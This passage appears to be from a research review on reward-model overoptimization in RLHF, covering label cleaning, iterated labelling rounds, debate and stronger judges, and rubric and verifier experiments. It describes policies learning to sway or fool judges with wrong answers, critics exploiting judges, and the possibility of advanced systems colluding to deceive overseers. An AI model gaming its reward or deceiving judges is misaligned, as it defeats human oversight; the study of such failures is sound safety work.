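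For example, suppose that a perfectly accurate reward model scores the better answer 0.01 points higher. With the KL penalty of 0.3 that Chen and colleagues used, the best policy would raise the odds of the better answer by only about 3%. If the gap were one point, the odds would rise 28-fold. A less accurate reward model with widely spaced scores could therefore improve the policy more in the same training run.

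The accurate reward models in the 2024 experiment may have had this problem, which would mean their policies were under-optimized, but the evidence is mixed. The best-performing reward models gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones on relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards on factuality.

### Cleaning a human preference dataset

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, reached the opposite conclusion after cleaning HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human judgements of AI assistants' replies. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies four times, and they kept pairs when at least three of the four verdicts agreed. They removed pairs with tied verdicts, toxic preferred replies, or identical or empty replies. This left 72,652 training pairs, and GPT-4 disagreed with the original human label on 20,938 of them, or 29%.

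They then trained Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-7B with DPO on the original and the cleaned data, using the same settings. Starling-34B, a separate reward model, gave higher average scores to the models trained on cleaned data. On a mixed test set, the score rose from −10.1 to −9.4 for Pythia-2.8B and from −9.3 to −9.0 for LLaMA-7B. Scores on the separate helpfulness and harmlessness tests also rose for both models.

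The team also ran PPO with four existing reward models of similar size. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on the cleaned mixed test set, the score Starling-34B gave the resulting policy, and how often human judges chose the policy's reply or the dataset's preferred reply when comparing the two.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Policy score | Human judges: win / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | −8.5 | 51% / 25% |
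| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | −8.2 | 58% / 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | −7.7 | 80% / 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | −7.5 | 80% / 2% |

More accurate reward models generally led to better policies. The one exception was on the helpfulness test, where the policy trained with Pythia-6.9B scored higher than the one trained with the more accurate Starling-7B. The four reward models also differed in developer and training data, so the DPO comparison tests label quality more directly.

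Even that comparison does not isolate random errors. Cleaning replaced many human judgements with GPT-4's, which may have their own systematic errors, and some of GPT-4's disagreements with people may reflect different values. Starling-34B learned from AI feedback, so it may favour the same kinds of reply as GPT-4. The human judges provide an independent check on the PPO results, but the team did not report a similar check for DPO.

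Liu and colleagues also reported scores only at the end of training, after one full pass through the data. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, most DPO runs with a weak penalty peaked within the first quarter of a pass. If the same happened in Liu and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the model had already passed their peaks, and the cleaned labels could have raised the peak, delayed it or only slowed the decline that followed.

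## Collecting fresh labels as the policy changes

In most of the experiments so far, labelling ended before optimization began. The reward model learned from the starting policy's answers, then scored the answers the policy produced during optimization. Developers can instead work in rounds, in which they optimize for a while, collect judgements of the new policy's answers and retrain the reward model before continuing.

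Labelling in rounds improves coverage much more efficiently than collecting more or cleaner labels on old answers. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in a million attempts, and the optimized policy gives it once in a hundred. About one in 500,000 pairs of answers from the starting policy would contain such an answer, compared with about one in 50 pairs from the optimized policy.

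### Why old labels lose their relevance

Even unlimited labels on old answers may not be enough. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue as follows:

1. With unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers, training finds the reward model that best predicts people's judgements of those answers.
2. After the policy has moved, developers need the reward model that best predicts judgements of its current answers.
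3. The two can differ if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly, which is the normal case.

In the earlier toy model of quality and style, suppose that c = 1, labellers overrate confident answers by 0.5, and there are unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers. True reward peaks at t = 2, when the average style has moved from 0 to 1. If labellers compare answers from this policy, their choices reflect that extra confidence makes the answers worse. The best straight-line fit to −s² around s = 1 has a slope of −2, so the retrained reward model gives style a weight of about 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, and further optimization lowers the average style.

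With retraining after every small step, the average style settles at 0.25, where the labellers' bias and the true penalty cancel out. Quality keeps rising, so the peak in true reward disappears. The labellers' bias remains and permanently lowers true reward by about 0.06.

Ackermann and colleagues propose reweighting old labels as a cheaper alternative to collecting new ones. When they retrain the reward model, they weight each label by how much more likely the current policy is to produce each of its two answers, multiplying the two ratios. If both answers are now three times as likely, the label counts nine times. They report that this produced better policies than standard PPO or DPO on Reddit summaries and a chatbot task. But their error guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest weight, and the weights grow as the policy changes. Reweighting also can't show how people would judge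 an answer that nobody has labelled.

### The predicted gain from k rounds

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning law, R = d(α − β log d), to predict the benefit of working in rounds. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy a total distance d. The second assumption fits the steady growth of d in their PPO runs.

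One round of length d/k then adds

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β log d + β log k)

and k rounds add k times as much:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The gold reward is higher by βd log k than in a single round of the same total length, while the α term is unchanged. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to noise, and β mostly to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. The formula therefore fits the idea that fresh labels improve coverage without removing noise.

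Setting the slope to zero shows that k rounds multiply the peak's distance and height by k and its KL divergence by k². The table uses the same invented constants as before, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and gives gold reward in standard deviations of the starting policy's gold scores.

| Rounds (k) | Gold reward at 7.4 nats | KL divergence at the peak | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
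| 2 | 2.30 | 30 nats | 2.72 |
| 4 | 3.24 | 118 nats | 5.44 |
| 8 | 4.19 | 473 nats | 10.87 |

The last row is hard to believe, since it puts the average answer almost 11 standard deviations above the starting average. At a fixed distance, the formula also gives an unlimited gain as k grows, because the logarithmic law's slope is infinite at the origin and each short round starts there again. Gao and colleagues expect the result to hold only up to some maximum k and the law itself to fail below some minimum distance. They did not test either limit or run any experiments in rounds.

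Under the first assumption, β is the same in round four as in round one, so the fourth reward model must be as reliable around the third policy as the first was around the starting policy. That presumably takes a similar number of new labels each round. The formula therefore compares one batch of labels with k batches, and does not show what happens when a developer divides one batch into k parts.

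### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, collected fresh labels over four rounds of training. They used the same 7-billion-parameter gold model as Coste and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter policy, and proxy reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The team then trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty. They used eight random seeds for almost every setting and measured gold reward on 2,000 other instructions.

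In the first round, the policy overoptimized so badly that the gold reward fell below its starting level beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. In the fourth round, the gold reward stayed positive even at high KL divergence, as long as each round restarted from the original policy.

The team compared three ways of using the accumulated labels:

- Pooling trains the reward model on every label so far, which makes 4,000 by the fourth round.
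- Sampling draws an equal share from each round and keeps the total at 1,000.
- The third option uses only the latest 1,000 labels.

Pooling gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Sampling was slightly better than using only the latest labels. Requiring every instruction to appear exactly once in the sample made little difference.

Training on only the latest 1,000 labels was the weakest of these options, but it is the most informative about coverage. In round four, a reward model trained this way had no more data than the first reward model, yet it allowed much more optimization before the gold reward collapsed. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled answers. Producing that policy had required 3,000 earlier labels, however.

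Pooling probably helped because these reward models had very few labels, and because each round started again from the original policy and passed through the region that the oldest labels covered. When the proxies were small, averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest model alone. With the larger proxies, an ensemble came close to pooling by the fourth round.

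The choice of starting policy mattered even more. When each round continued from the previous round's overoptimized policy, the policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's answers after prolonged optimization. They also tried starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved from round to round, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover, and the method still performed worse than restarting from the original policy.

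The gap between proxy score and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design. The team also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors on extreme answers. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

These results match the formula's prediction that further rounds help by diminishing amounts, but not its explanation of why they help. In the formula, the bonus at a fixed distance is proportional to log k, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The formula assumes that each round continues where the last one stopped, but this worked worst in the experiment. Restarting from the original policy worked best. Each round then covers the whole distance again with a better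 reward model, so the gain comes from improved α and β, which the formula holds constant.

The experiment is not a fair test of the formula. Gao and colleagues imagined short rounds, each covering a fraction of the distance. Wolf and colleagues gave every round the full 6,000 steps, so the second round could begin from a policy already past its peak. They did not estimate α and β in each round, and nobody seems to have checked whether the distances covered in successive rounds can be added together.

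There is also no general guarantee that rounds converge. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues define a stable reward model as one that retraining would leave unchanged after a policy has been optimized against it. Known convergence proofs require that a small change in the reward model change the policy's answers only slightly. PPO does not generally meet this condition, because a slightly different reward model can lead it to a very different policy.

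### Reward models updated during training

Several studies from 2026 shorten the rounds until the reward model changes almost continuously. Few of them measure a gold peak.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma policy and simulated the human labellers with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. This reward model was trained on real human feedback, and its choices were sampled from Bradley-Terry probabilities. The same simulated rater then judged how often each trained policy beat the starting one. The paper plots this win rate against the number of labels rather than KL divergence, so the results give some indication of a peak's height but not of the KL divergence at which it occurs.

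They also found that fresh labels do not prevent the win rate from falling. In earlier online algorithms, which update the reward model and the policy after every small batch, the win rate rose and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse policies. The team instead changed the policy update. In their algorithm, the training signal for an answer is the predicted chance that it beats a rival answer, minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to every signal prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate. This changes neither the rater nor how the algorithm collects labels, so at least part of the fall must have come from how the policy was learning.

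In some settings, retraining can make matters worse. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy writes the answers on which the next reward model trains, and so influences its own future reward. They simulated a policy choosing a point in ten-dimensional space, where true reward had a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small neural network, retrained after every 15 policy steps on the latest 50 points and their exact true rewards. The policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away, so true reward fell even though the labels were fresh and exact. This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one could help substantially.

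Gauthier and colleagues penalize answers that the reward model seems to overrate. One version of their method needs no true labels and bases the correction on the change in an answer's score between the last two reward models. If retraining cut the score from 2 to 1.5, the policy receives an additional penalty, because the score is probably still too high. They also tested a variant of this version on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Another language model preferred the variant's answers to those of the standard method 54.6% of the time, excluding ties. A version that used the true labels won 63.2% of the time. For the Llama model, they report only these final comparisons and no gold curve.

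Other methods update the reward model without new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and retrains its final layers at every step. It treats the highest-scoring answer in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on a test set of preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%. On Reddit summaries, the policy's win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. These figures come from the finished models, so they do not show whether or where true quality peaked.

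A method of this kind cannot learn from its labels that a top-scoring answer is bad, because the score decides the label. Any correction has to come from the policy's activations. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* concludes from related work that purely self-generated rewards often fail and that developers still need outside human preference data. It also suggests that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other could settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

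Two of the most recent papers track quality throughout training, but neither measures it with a gold reward that also supplied the labels. *CoRe* (2026) continually refits a reward model on the current output of a video generator and plots imaging quality alongside reward. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) keeps the reward model fixed. A separate language model looks for new kinds of reward hacking in the policy's answers and describes them, and a judge penalizes answers that match the descriptions. The paper plots the reward model's score and a benchmark score over training.

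### One large batch or several rounds

Wolf and colleagues added labels with each additional round, so their results don't show how best to use a fixed number of labels. They did not train a reward model on 4,000 labels from the original policy's answers, the comparison a developer would want.

Asghari and colleagues did compare methods at equal numbers of labels, up to about 200,000:

| Method | When it collects labels | Which answers the rater compares |
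|---|---|---|
| Offline | All before optimization | Two random answers from the starting policy |
| Periodic | In rounds of 25,600 | Two random answers from the latest policy |
| Online | In batches of 64 | Two random answers from the latest policy |
| Information-directed | In batches of 64 | The two answers, out of 16, whose comparison the reward model is least certain about |

The three methods that spread out their labels did much better than the offline one. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method with 200,000. The team projects a thousandfold advantage at a million labels, but that figure comes from extending a fitted curve well beyond the data.

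The tenfold gain is not all due to timing, because the information-directed method also chooses which responses to compare, and both online methods use a different policy update from the others. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the information-directed method would compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." Comparing the periodic and offline methods gives the cleanest test of timing, since both train the reward model and the policy in the same way, and the periodic method just starts again with all the labels collected so far. The periodic method's design also worked best for Wolf and colleagues. For both methods, the team kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, so training past its peak does not explain why the offline method lost.

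This advantage is compatible with the logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues, in which extra labels bring small returns, because their model treats the rewards of different answers as unrelated. In that model, a better policy cannot lead labellers to better answers that nobody has seen yet. With real language models, labellers in the second round compare answers that are already better on average than those in the first.

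A developer can still split the labelling budget into too many rounds. According to the formula of Gao and colleagues, the peak gain from a round is never less than α, however large β is. If α stayed the same, splitting the labels into more rounds would always increase the total gain eventually. That cannot hold when each round has only a handful of labels. Optimizing against a reward model trained on fewer comparisons than their threshold of about 2,000 would produce a second policy not worth labelling. The first batch needs to be large enough to train a usable reward model. Pooling the labels then makes smaller batches practical in later rounds.

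*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that if the policy rarely gives the best answer, labellers may never see that answer in samples from the policy. Fresh labels then cover the policy's current mistakes well but provide little information about better answers it could have given.

Working in rounds also costs more per label. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) lists frequent human feedback, repeated updates to large models and continuous deployment among the expenses, and proposes combining an existing dataset with a smaller number of new labels. In simulations, a gold model answers at once, but human labellers have to be available each time the policy changes, and training may have to wait for them. A tenfold saving in labels would justify considerable extra expense, but that estimate comes from one team with one simulated rater and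 has not been repeated with people.

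## Experiments with better overseers: stronger judges and debate

Collecting more labels, or labeling more often, cannot correct an overseer's consistent mistakes, so researchers have tried replacing the overseer with a more capable judge or using debate to help a weak one. In 2026, several teams optimized policies under overseers of different quality and checked the results against an independent source of truth.

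### Judge as reward and judge as labeller

A judge can compare answers to produce labels for training a reward model, or it can provide the reward itself by scoring each of the policy's answers during training. Human overseers usually have to be labellers because they can't read every answer in a training run. Language models are fast enough for either role.

When the judge's verdicts are used directly as the reward, no separate reward model has to learn from labels, so any overoptimization comes from the judge's errors. This makes the effect of a better judge easier to measure, but the results leave out the losses that occur when a reward model learns imperfectly from good labels. A language model that judges ordinary answers well may also misjudge the unusual ones that optimization produces.

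### How much debate improves a judge's verdicts

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether debate makes verdicts more accurate before any optimization takes place. One model solved a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave reasons. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The comparison was consultancy, in which the judge heard the solver's arguments but no critic.

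The problems were programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids. A program can check the answers to both. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers and has a maximum of 100. The table shows how much the score changed when debate replaced consultancy.

| Task | Solver and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
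|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The small changes in the second and third rows are within the margin of error. In the other three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less checking when a critic took part. gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and 16–31% under debate. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking were either both present or both absent in each of the five pairings, so the experiment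 cannot show which matters more.

Debate mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, it cut the share of incorrect answers that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the share of correct answers they rejected. Under optimization, accepting fewer wrong answers is probably more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones, because a policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts but has nothing to exploit in the judge's rejection of correct ones.

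Elasky and colleagues did not train any policies, and they warn that better labels do not guarantee better or more robust policies.

### Debate during training

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a policy, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, on competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a judge's verdict as the reward. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. It could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. The team used an answer key only to measure results, not to train the policy.

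In the baseline, the policy wrote a solution, the judge voted on it eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in the solution's favour. In debate, the policy also played a critic, who wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team also trained one policy that was rewarded using the answer key, to estimate the best achievable result.

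| Reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% | No decline in the rest of training |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate raised peak accuracy by about two percentage points, or 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps, later than in the baseline. Debate was slower partly because the team used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable, and because only half of each batch trained the solver.

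Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important than the extra two points, since a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training. They estimate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent evidence. The estimate pools three baseline runs and four debate runs, and the debate runs used different settings.

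To see why accuracy fell, the team tracked how often the judge's verdicts agreed with the answer key. Agreement declined steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer under debate. The baseline policy learned to present wrong solutions in ways that swayed the judge. One of these habits appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Under debate, the policy still took shortcuts but did not develop the same habits.

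A smaller experiment suggests that such habits spread easily. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, mathematical skill carried over to new problems much less well, but the ability to convince the judge declined less. The team thinks this is probably because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

### Weaker judges and critics who win too often

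The team also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to under fifty words. The baseline policy then exploited it faster. Adding a critique helped, and adding the solver's rebuttal helped more. With both, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they measured only verdicts on fixed answers.

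The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. The team limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. They think debate training will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players. The critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late training it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them.

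In a preliminary test, the team also tried to help the judge by showing it two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred, but the policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Most oversight labels are comparisons like these, so the result may matter for reward models too, although the team did not train one.

Related experiments have had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest the difference arose because Wells's policy could already solve most of its problems before training.

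### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Turning off the judge's reasoning made it less capable and also left it further behind the policy, so the experiment cannot show which change made the judge easier to exploit. Wang (2026) tried to separate the two effects in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by pairing judges with policies of different sizes.

The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Wang tested eight judges in 12 pairings, using each judge's confidence that an answer was correct as the reward, with no KL penalty. The judges did not see the answer key, which Wang used to measure accuracy on 200 held-out problems.

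The table shows the six pairings with Qwen2.5 judges and two control runs that used the answer key as the reward. A judge's AUC, measured before training, is the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. The fooled fraction is 0 when the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than at the start, and 1 when it accepts all of them.

| Judge parameters | Policy parameters | Judge AUC | Starting accuracy | Largest gain (at step) | Accuracy at step 150 | Steps until fooled fraction reached 0.3 |
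|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.740 | 0.33 | +0.015 (20) | 0.09 | 14 |
| 3 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.844 | 0.33 | 0.000 (30) | 0.25 | 17 |
| 7 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.885 | 0.33 | +0.026 (110) | 0.33 | 49 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.677 | 0.61 | +0.037 (40) | 0.43 | 17 |
| 3 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.808 | 0.61 | +0.030 (70) | 0.59 | 23 |
| 7 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.873 | 0.61 | +0.034 (60) | 0.61 | 45 |
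| Answer key | 0.5 billion | – | 0.33 | +0.048 (100) | 0.32 | – |
| Answer key | 1.5 billion | – | 0.61 | +0.055 (120) | 0.65 | – |

The largest gains under a judge are about the size of one standard error, so the steps at which they occurred are mostly due to chance. Wang says that the study does not measure overoptimization in the sense of the 2022 scaling experiments, because accuracy never clearly rose before it fell. Even with the answer key as the reward, the smaller policy had no detectable gain and the larger one gained only about five points, so there was little room for a peak.

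The choice of judge greatly affected how far accuracy fell. With the weakest judges, the smaller policy lost most of its accuracy, ending at 0.02 with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, both policies finished at their starting accuracy. That judge still accepted about half of the wrong answers by the end, so it limited the loss of accuracy but did not measurably improve either policy.

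The 7-billion-parameter judge resisted exploitation longer than the 3-billion-parameter judge, and its lead over the policy does not explain the difference. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a greater lead over the smaller policy, in both parameters and skill, than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The pattern is similar in KL divergence. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 at 5.0 to 7.3 nats with the 3-billion-parameter judge, and at 13.5 to 15.8 nats with the 7-billion-parameter one. This is some of the most direct evidence that a better overseer postpones exploitation, but it comes from few runs, and only two of the four with the stronger judge recorded this measure.

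Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC tended to end up less fooled (a correlation of −0.69). Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead over the policy. A judge's size alone is also a poor predictor of how much it will be fooled. Among judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families, the final fooled fraction ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

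### Weak and strong verifiers for open-ended answers

Medical and scientific questions often have no single correct answer, so developers can write a rubric for each question, listing weighted criteria such as mentioning a particular risk. A language model acting as verifier decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used such rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. They compared both verifiers with a panel of three frontier models that applied the same rubrics. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

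They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200, and by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of its gain. With the strong verifier, the score was 0.316 at the last checkpoint and still rising, so any peak would be higher and later than with the weak verifier.

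The team measured exploitation as the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak verifier, exploitation rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When the team repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, exploitation again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that two policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, although here the policies optimized against a judge instead of a learned reward model.

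With the strong verifier, exploitation showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Even so, roughly one new credit in five was undeserved. Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting an answer that met only part of a criterion, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

A better verifier cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Using the rubric, the panel of three models preferred the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. It rated the trained policy's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% penalized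 errors or unwanted content.

Whether the strong verifier's run had passed a peak therefore depends on which measure is treated as ground truth. Its HealthBench score was still rising, but its overall quality was lower than before training. HealthBench mostly rewards responses for what they include, which may explain part of the difference. The strong verifier reduced the loss of overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, on a seven-point scale. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they cannot say how much the results would vary between runs.

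### Verifiers with known errors

In the rubric experiment, the panel could make the same mistakes as the verifiers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task whose correct answers a program can compute exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's level of access. The model must state the decision and cite the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so the program can find every minimal set that would settle each decision and score the model's explanation against those sets.

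The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact verifier and with verifiers that each had a known flaw. The true reward started at 0.731. The table shows the final true reward on 96 held-out cases, with two figures where the team ran two seeds.

| Verifier | Flaw | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
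| Language-model judge | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | Accepts any set of features large enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

Under the last two verifiers, the model learned to cite more features than mattered. In the first run with the sufficiency verifier, the proxy score on held-out cases ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell below its starting level. With the outcome-only verifier, nearly every answer contained the right decision from the start, so they all received the same reward, and the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. The language-model judge did no measurable harm, but the team trained with it only once.

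The team also added random errors to the exact verifier. With a 5% error rate per feature, the true reward still reached 0.821, but at 15% it ended below its starting level.

Before training, the team had measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They found that the true reward lost, compared with the exact verifier, was roughly

loss ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal

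where b was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which overrate explanations on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which underrate them. For example, a verifier with a selection error of 20% and a usable signal in 60% of steps would cost about 0.22 if it were optimistic and 0.09 if it were pessimistic. An optimistic verifier gives the policy a bad habit to learn, whereas a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good answers.

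The constants changed when the team repeated the experiment with different software and a second model. The loss from the sufficiency verifier was positive in all ten repeat runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Optimistic verifiers were still more harmful for the same selection error.

Selection error is one minus accuracy on comparisons, and earlier experiments found that accuracy to be a poor guide to robustness. Selection error probably worked better here because the test explanations included heavily padded ones, the kind that optimization later produced. A test on ordinary explanations might not have revealed the flaw. The team plotted the true reward throughout each run but calculated the loss only from its final value, so the formula does not predict where a peak would occur.

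### When the overseen system grows stronger

A judge that is good enough for one policy may be too weak for its successor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight depends on the ability of both sides. They treated oversight as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400))

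A guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning, and a guard rated 400 points lower has about a 9% chance. The researchers rated each model's skill in four games and related it to the model's general ability, measured by its rating on a public chatbot leaderboard.

In debate, the judge was the guard and the debaters were the opponents. On a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hiding and finding flaws in code, greater ability helped the opponent more than the guard.

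The researchers then considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so two steps that each have an 80% chance of success will both succeed only 64% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that the best number of steps would give a success rate of 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The rates fell as the overseen systems became stronger.

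These games involved no optimization against the judge. They suggest why debate may be a better basis for oversight than the other protocols, but debate's estimated chance of failure was still nearly half. Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Judges whose labels train a reward model

No published study seems to have varied the overseer's quality, trained a reward model on the resulting labels and then located the gold peak, though several come close. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on a strong model's labels, but they varied the number of labels and the amount of random error rather than the overseer's ability.

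*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used weak models to label data for stronger ones. In one experiment, OPT-125M supplied labels for OPT-1.3B, which has about ten times as many parameters. OPT-1.3B averaged 70.0 under a gold reward when trained on the 30% of labels in which the weak model was most confident, compared with 66.7 when trained on all of the weak model's labels and 65.7 when trained on human labels. A weak overseer can therefore supply useful labels if developers can tell which ones to trust. These scores are for finished models, so they do not show when the gold reward peaked.

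The information in each label may matter as much as its accuracy. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that learns from an expert model's feedback. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized within 200 steps in every round, even though fresh feedback corrected the reward model each round. When the reward model also learned from the expert's written comments, it withstood more optimization. The same expert gave the feedback in both cases, so the comparison is about what the labels contained.

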